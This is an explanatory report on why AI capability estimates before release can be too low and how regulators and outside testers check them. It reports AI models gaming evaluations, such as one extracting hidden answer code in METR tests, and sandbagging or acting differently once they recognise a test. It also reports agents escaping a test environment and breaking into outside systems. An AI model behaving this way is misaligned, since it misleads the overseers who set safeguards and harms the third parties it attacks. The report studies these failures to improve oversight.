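# Correcting AI capability estimates that prove too low after release

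## What a pre-deployment capability estimate decides

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests it for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The developer then states what it thinks the model can do in each area of risk, based on the results, and uses this capability estimate to decide how much protection the model needs. If the developer judges that the model would be of no use to a would-be bioterrorist, it releases the model with ordinary precautions. Otherwise, it adds filters, limits who may use the model, or withholds it. If the estimate is too low, the public gets a model with weaker precautions than it needs, and someone has to notice and correct the error.

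AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. These documents set out a developer's capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The European Union and three American states have also written parts of the practice into law.

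### How a test result becomes a safeguard

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the evaluation process into four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for dangerous tasks such as helping to release a pathogen. Next, they try as hard as they can to get the model to complete the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, that triggers an action, such as holding back the release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

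The tests differ considerably in cost and in what they prove. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A developer may compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. It may test for one skill that experts believe attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique in the case of novices. Or it may have novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it.

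These results mean little until the developer compares them with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at that level, and at the next level, "Critical", it also requires them during development. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capability, such as filtering dangerous requests, restricting access, and protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

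Reduced to symbols, the decision is short. Let *s* be the score that the model reached in testing and *T* the score that corresponds to the threshold. Let *m* be the safety margin, the distance that the developer keeps between the two to allow for error and later improvement. The developer may release the model without the stronger safeguard only if

*s* + *m* < *T*.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its model on 100 hacking tasks and requires a stronger safeguard if the score reaches 60. The model solves 42, and the developer adds a margin of 10 in case the test underestimates its ability. Since the total of 52 is below 60, the developer releases the model without the safeguard. Six months later, outside researchers give the same model better tools and it solves 65. The original test missed at least 23 points of ability, though a margin of 18 would have been enough to require the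 safeguard. With 100 tasks and a 42% success rate, chance in the selection of tasks can alone move the score nearly 10 points either way at the 95% confidence level, so the 10-point margin left almost nothing to cover weak testing.

A larger margin means that some models will carry restrictions they do not need. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) acknowledges this drawback when it refers to mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. A template framework that METR (2025) based on the Code lists "appropriate safety margins" as a requirement. Deciding how many points are appropriate is harder, because it depends on what a test can prove.

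### Why a test gives a lower bound and a release needs an upper one

If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks of that kind, and no later finding will change that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers reword their prompts, allow repeated attempts, connect the model to software tools through a surrounding program called scaffolding, or train it further on the task. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers have "no principled methods" for telling whether they have reached the model's limit. The shortfall can be large. New scaffolding raised one model's success rate at exploiting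 a class of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

If *c* is the model's true capability, testing establishes that *c* is at least *s*. But a decision to release without the stronger safeguard relies on *c* being below *T*, which does not follow from a low *s*. To reach that conclusion, the developer has to assume that *c* is no greater than *s* + *m*, meaning that testing missed no more than the margin *m*. Running another thousand tasks of the same sort would reduce the sampling error but would not make that assumption any less doubtful.

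Capability is easier to estimate when the risk is misuse by people, because the developer only needs to know what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. If the testers are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, their best result is an upper limit on what the attacker could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, under certain conditions. Testers should have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the means to train it for the dangerous task. The weights must also stay secret, since an attacker who has them can do nearly everything the testers can. Even then, a state with its own experts may elicit more than the testers do. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard.

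If the concern is that a model will act harmfully on its own, there is no attacker to compare the testers with. The model might use abilities that no human tester had found, so the testers' estimate would have to come close to the model's true limit.

The industry's methods are indirect ways to argue for a ceiling on capability. They help, but each relies on an assumption that the test itself cannot check. If developers underestimated an older model, comparing a new model with it can make the new estimate too low as well, although the older model's record of public use provides evidence that no laboratory test can. Testing for a missing skill works only if experts have correctly identified what stops attackers. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations "cannot" set upper bounds is therefore right about a model's full ability but too strong about misuse. A developer can sometimes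 defend a ceiling on misuse if it keeps the weights secure and tests the model harder than its adversaries would.

### Five ways an estimate can look too low

When a model does something its developer had judged it unable to do, an observer sees only the discrepancy, which could have arisen in at least five ways.

In an honest measurement error, testers miss a capability despite doing what competent testers would have done at the time. The remedy is to correct the estimate, add the missing safeguard and keep a wider margin next time. Punishment would do harm because it would give developers a reason not to recheck their estimates.

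Careless testing can produce the same score, for example when testers give the model one attempt and no tools, or mistake refusals for inability. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to check whether a low score reflects a model that declined to answer. Testing was careless, rather than honestly mistaken, if it fell short of the standard of work available at the time. Raising the margin alone would let the poor work continue, so the response has to change the developer's methods by requiring a standard of testing, records of what the testers tried, and a reviewer outside the company who reads those records.

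A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately do worse than it can (sandbagging). Random sampling errors tend to average out over many runs, but a model that holds back will do so each time, so careful, repeated testing makes testers more confident in a wrong number. They need a different kind of test. One proposal is to train the model on the task until it shows its full ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply examples, which they cannot do for an attack that no human has thought of yet.

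An estimate can also be correct when it is made and later go out of date. If the developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools, the model's capability *c* rises while the published estimate *s* stays the same. Nobody is to blame, because nobody made an error. The problem is the lack of a duty to test again when the model or its surroundings change.

Knowing understatement differs from all of these because the developer already has the right answer. For example, it measured 65 and reported 42, or it arranged for the model to do badly, including by directing it to sandbag. More testing by the same developer would not help. Correcting this kind of error calls for investigators with access to internal records, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties.

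If outsiders build new scaffolding around unchanged weights and the score jumps, one could say either that the testers missed an existing ability or that the scaffolding added it. A sensible dividing line is whether competent testers could have built something similar at the time of the test. To apply it, an investigator needs to know what the testers tried. If the developer kept no record of this, the investigator can't tell its honest errors from its careless ones.

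### The rules, and whether any of them is a permit

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they set measurable risk tiers in advance and justify each release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including through recalls, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

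California's *SB 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes this as an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims.

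New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in effect from 1 January 2027. As amended, its duties closely match California's, including the revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

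The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes the same kind of filing rule from 2027. From 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to rerun the capability tests.

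The companies' voluntary safety frameworks underlie all of these. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds and seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The three state laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer but require large developers to follow the frameworks they write.

The state laws also distinguish among the five histories above. Each law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest error should qualify for the exemption, while a knowing understatement does not, because it was not made in good faith. Careless testing is harder to classify, because a developer can sincerely believe an estimate without good reason, and none of the three statutes defines "reasonable".

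None of these rules requires an official to approve a capability estimate before release. Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days, so the Office may have about a week to read it. The signatory itself still decides whether to proceed, under a commitment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In California, the public may first see the assessment on the day of release. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a permit, because a developer cannot lawfully deploy a model without filing a statement. But New York requires that statement to give only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and Illinois requires much the same, so the statement could be valid however wrong the developer's capability estimate was.

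A low capability estimate functions like a permit, though it is not one legally. It allows release with lighter safeguards, but the developer makes the estimate, sets the limit and grants itself permission. If the estimate proves too low, an authority usually has no approval of its own to withdraw. Correction has to start from a duty or promise that binds the developer or, in the EU, from the Commission's power to recall the model.

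## Why estimates come out too low

Testers can miss a model's ability because of how they prompt it, how many tries they allow, how much computing power they pay for, which tasks they choose and how they count a success. The model can also change after the test, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Most of these causes push the estimate down, and several can affect the same score. Some measured shortfalls have been the difference between near-total failure and a perfect score.

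### Weak prompting and missing tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into software, it needs scaffolding that runs its code, shows it the result and lets it try again, as a human attacker would. Tests without this scaffolding mainly measure how well the model can guess without feedback.

Meta's early cybersecurity tests underestimated how well models could exploit software flaws, and Meta took the low scores as evidence that the models were not dangerous. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, reran the tests with better prompting and tools such as a debugger. The score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not a dangerous hacker, but Meta's tests could not have detected it if it had been.

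Experienced testers underestimate models too. On part of RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Switching testers changed the score ten times as much as switching models did. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academics test AI, reports that METR has found something similar on other tasks where models act on their own.

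Testers can avoid mistaking refusals for inability by using a version of the model that complies with every request, but developers have been vague about whether their test versions do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later round of Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version refused.

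A determined user may not face the same refusals. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. A score lowered by refusals therefore reflects the model as ordinary customers use it, but the developer needs to know what the model could do if a criminal removed its safeguards.

### Too few attempts

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed one attempt on such tasks at the time, although someone using a model for research can usually run it several times and keep the best result.

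The effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that a model fails a task in all 20 of its tries. If it has a probability *p* of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A model that never succeeded in testing could still have a success rate of 14% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who gets ten tries will succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

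More testing helps, but slowly. For an attacker to have at most a 5% chance of success in ten tries, the success rate on a single try must be no more than about 0.5%. Testers would need to see about 584 failures in a row to establish that with 95% confidence. At these thresholds, they need about 58 failures for each try they expect an attacker to make, which is feasible for a short quiz but not for a task that takes the model all day.

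All of this assumes that the tries are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. That assumption fails if all 20 tries share a fault. If the testers forgot to connect a tool, the model would have failed 200 tries just as it failed 20, and the 14% bound does not apply to an attacker who connects the tool. The assumption also fails if the attacker learns from each failure, because later tries are then more likely to succeed.

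Dependence between tries at the same task can also make the danger smaller than the formula suggests. A model with an average success rate of 14% might always solve 14% of tasks and never solve the rest. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen task within ten tries would then be 14%, rather than the 78% the formula gives. To find out how much repeated tries help, testers have to repeat individual tasks as well as add new ones.

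Extra attempts help an attacker most when the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker knows immediately whether they have gained access, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell which of ten sets of instructions was correct. Developers should therefore choose the number of attempts to suit the threat, and also report the score for a single attempt so that others can see how much the extra attempts changed the result.

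### Small inference budgets

Models also do better when they can work for longer. A recent model can write out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each step uses computing power. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes particularly large gains from this extra work on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Testers who limit computing power to save money are measuring what an attacker with little money could do with the model.

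Gringras and Salahshoor come closest to measuring how far estimates fall short. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, at the model's highest reasoning setting. Using published comparisons, they estimated that such a score would fall to 90% of its value with less reasoning, 53% with weaker scaffolding, and 69% with poorer tools.

Multiplying these together leaves about 33%, which would reduce a score of 80.8% to about 27%. The inputs are rough. Each comparison also involved a change of model, so the settings alone probably lower the score by less, and a model may be able to make up for a missing tool by reasoning for longer. Still, nine settings that each preserve 90% of the score would together leave only 39% of it, and a developer who checked them one at a time might think each loss too small to matter.

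### What changes after the test

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. This work can continue after release, so even a correct estimate can become outdated.

Developers could anticipate some of this underestimation. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers should train special versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those. According to the author, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist when the model is released, because people keep inventing better scaffolding. The author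 agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

A later improvement may make an estimate too low by as much as an avoidable error would, even when nobody is to blame for missing it. If weaker scaffolding really does preserve only 53% of a score, better scaffolding could nearly double it. A careful developer has to leave room for such improvements in its safety margin even when its testing was excellent.

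### Tests that are too short or too narrow

A test cannot show ability beyond its hardest tasks. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. By that summer, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's newer set took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on the few long ones.

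The uncertainty grows as a model nears the limit of what the test can measure. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the top of the range was about twice the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours with a range from 5 to 40 hours, the top of which was about three and a half times the estimate. The problem persisted in November, when METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

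Estimates can come out too low when tests cover too few kinds of ability. Most tests of AI research ability focus on software engineering and leave out other parts of the job, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them. When Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical abilities, it mentioned open-ended testing but published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Such tests cannot show whether a model could guide a novice through a failed experiment.

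Testers cannot reliably fill such gaps by assuming that a model is about as good at an untested skill as at a tested one. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simple. A low score in one skill is therefore weak evidence about a related skill.

### Disputed scoring

Even after a model has finished its tasks, testers may disagree about what it achieved. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

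METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none published; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the top of the resulting range is more than a year of round-the-clock work.

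If a developer had set a capability threshold at 50 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards. The right rule also depends on the risk. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can write good software should not count stolen answers, but one who is worried about hacking should examine them closely, because breaking a test's rules to find a hidden file is a small example of hacking.

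METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion may well be correct, but the scores came from the developer, and the trend only indicates what a typical new model can do, whereas testing is meant to find out whether this model is typical.

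Some developers have since reduced the cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited gaps in scoring across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch story. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate makes a score easier to interpret if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

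### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Models have become good at telling tests from ordinary use. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, nine models read 1,000 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks.

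Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, in a document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because of this awareness.

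Recognising a test makes the estimate less accurate only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is more complicated than warnings about test recognition suggest. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a model heeded warnings it came across during a long task. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although models might be expected to behave better when they think someone is watching.

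A model's success depended on what it took the test to be about. When it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it took the test to be about resisting planted malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a real warning then looks like a trick. In an experiment to check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

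The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Other results point the other way. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was measuring its behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. If a test leaves room for both reactions, its designers cannot assume they know whether awareness will raise or lower the score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that awareness could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour.

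These studies measured behavior rather than ability, so they don't show how many points to add to a capability estimate. They do suggest that awareness can lower a capability score even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. A model that misunderstands a task's purpose may competently do the wrong thing, which testers will record as a failure.

Sandbagging is intentional underperformance. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that a model might temporarily underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either by its own choice or because people told it to. A model with bad aims might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. If a developer gives the order, the case resembles Volkswagen's, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road.

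Nobody can tell from a score alone how much sandbagging lowered it, because a model that hides an ability well scores the same as one that lacks it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biology tests than expected progress would suggest, and thezvi raised the possibility of sandbagging but said the worry came more from general caution than from the scores. A small shortfall has many possible explanations, and testers need other evidence to choose between them, such as the model's internal workings, which outsiders can rarely examine, or its performance in ordinary use.

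### Sizing a safety margin from past errors

The safety margin that a developer adds to a score before comparing it with the threshold should reflect how wrong such scores usually are. A developer could find this out by recording, for each past model, how far the score at release fell below the best score that anyone later got from the same model on the same test.

Suppose a developer has records for nine models, with errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 14 and 20 points. A margin equal to the average error, 8 points, would be a poor choice because it would have been too small for three of the models. A margin of 20 points would have covered all nine.

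There is a simple rule for how much protection the largest past error gives. If the next model's error comes from the same distribution as the previous *n*, each of the *n* + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest (ignoring ties). The chance that the new one exceeds all the old ones is therefore

1 / (*n* + 1).

With nine records, this is one in ten. The developer needs nineteen records to bring it down to one in twenty. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, where a model scored 42 against a threshold of 60, a margin of 20 would have brought the total to 62, and the developer would have added the safeguard. The true error was 23 points, so the margin was too small to cover it but large enough to produce the right decision.

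OpenAI has done something similar for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 public conversations, generating new replies from five of its models. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour with its best estimates of the rates in real use, to see how far off each prediction was. Developers could keep the same kind of record for dangerous capabilities, although real outcomes are harder to observe there because attackers do not report their successes.

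The weak point is the assumption that the next error will be like previous ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of capability, apparently starting when reasoning models arrived in 2024, although the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. Error records from before then cannot include errors from giving a reasoning model too small a budget, because there were no such models to test. They will also contain few errors due to evaluation awareness if models at the time rarely recognised a test.

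Even if errors grew at a steady rate, a margin based on older models would be too small. If they grew by a quarter with each generation, for example, a 20-point margin based on models from three generations ago would need to be 39 points today. Error records for the newest models are the most relevant but the least complete. Outsiders may have had two years to improve on an old model's score but only two months to improve on a recent one, so a 4-point error recorded for a recent model is only the largest found so far.

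Poor reporting makes errors in these estimates harder to identify. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full academic papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a higher score later reveals an error in the original test or just reflects different settings.

A developer should therefore treat the margin from its records as a minimum, give more weight to recent models and add something for growth. It should not use the margin as a substitute for good testing. To cover an error like the one in Meta's tests, the margin would have to be 95 points out of 100. With a threshold of 60, even a model that scored zero would then need the stronger safeguard, so testing would not affect the decision. Margins are useful for the errors that remain after testers have given the model the proper tools, enough attempts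 and a realistic budget.

### The case that estimates are too high

Some critics think that capability tests exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's time horizon partly on the grounds that its tasks are unrealistic. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while real work involves unclear goals, other people and incompatible systems, so success in a test may not carry over.

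Several of the cases above support this view. Meta's test reached 100% without showing a dangerous ability. If METR had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, it would have credited the model with tasks that take people weeks. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved better in real use than in the test. Models can also do well on tests because they have seen the answers. A 2024 audit by Balloccu and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that models had been exposed to about 4.7 million test samples in a single year.

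Overestimating capabilities also does harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. If some of those models would have given no such help, the safeguards restricted biologists and other legitimate users needlessly.

But this objection is mostly about what a score means, while under-elicitation makes the score itself too low. A model may be able to solve 65 practice tasks when its testers recorded 42, and solving 65 may still not make anyone dangerous. There is no reason to expect the error in measuring the score and the error in interpreting it to be the same size.

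A developer that believes tests exaggerate the danger can openly raise the threshold. If a model that solves 60 practice tasks poses no serious risk, the developer can set the threshold at 75 and publish its reasons, which critics can then dispute. A developer that instead keeps the threshold at 60 and tests half-heartedly is hoping that two unknown errors will cancel out, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they do.

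## How outsiders check a developer's estimate

An outsider can show that a capability estimate is too low by testing the same model and getting a higher score. To find out why the first score was low, the outsider also needs the developer's records, or an employee willing to explain how the tests went. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand both the model and the records. Almost everyone else needs the developer's permission or has to wait until the model is on the market.

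### A higher score from the same model

METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on tasks where Anthropic reported 0.21. The scores were easy to compare because METR had built and published the tasks, so both teams could run the same ones on the same model. The gap therefore came from either luck or a difference in how the teams ran the model.

Luck is easy to check when the number of tasks is known. In the hypothetical case from the first section, the developer's model solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks, and outside researchers later got it to solve 65. If the two teams drew different tasks from the same pool, the standard error of the difference is

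√(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points. The gap of 23 points is more than three times as large, so luck is a poor explanation. A gap of 8 points would have proved very little.

The outsider then has to determine whether the higher score crosses the capability threshold. METR's result showed that Anthropic's testing had missed a good deal, but it did not by itself establish that Anthropic had left out a safeguard the model needed.

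This method works for tests that outsiders can obtain. Developers keep many of their biology and hacking tasks private, for good reason. The public version of a model also refuses some tasks, so an outsider's score may be too low as well. Outsiders also can't force a correction. METR could publish its number, as Google's Project Zero did after rerunning Meta's tests, but neither could make a developer change its safeguards.

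### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

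Officials checking a capability estimate would want the test logs, including the number of attempts, the tools the model had and any results the developer left out of its report. If the developer knowingly understated the model's capabilities, the logs should show it. No document will contain a higher score that the developer never got, but the logs could still show that the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools, which is a reason to test it again.

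A warning can also come from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. A majority of the members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel cannot demand documents from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but is not required to.

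The strongest check is the AI Office's own evaluation of the model. *Article 92* allows this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is running. It can have all the access the provider's own employees have, and the provider may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

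Such access would address several causes of low scores. Evaluators who hold the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and those who can examine its internal state have some chance of noticing that it is holding back. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Without that power, a developer could learn the test questions from the logs and prepare its next model for them.

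The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a list drawn up after an open call, or through ordinary public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably unavoidable because the people with the most practice at testing advanced models often got it by working with the developers. The provider may object in writing to an expert, and experts must keep what they learn confidential.

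Providers have further protections if the Commission moves towards a fine. They get its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. They can see the documents behind the findings with other companies' secrets removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new request restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

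The Commission may reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. A developer whose low estimate once satisfied officials could therefore face the same questions again after a better test. However, neither Article 92 nor the Regulation sets a deadline for finishing an evaluation or requires the Commission to publish the result.

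All this depends on the Commission knowing about the model. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, usually by passing the Act's threshold for training computation. The provider may argue, often based on a low capability estimate, that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

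The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when the provider has not notified it. The reasoning, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, covers both providers that failed to notify and models that nobody had realised were powerful enough, so designation does not imply bad faith. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation does not change the developer's estimate, but it requires the provider to evaluate and reduce the model's systemic risks.

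### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission had little hands-on experience when these powers began. Earlier in the year it had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models.

In accidents over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the European Commission before the public found out.

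The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq says 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th. The Commission asked how developers kept people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

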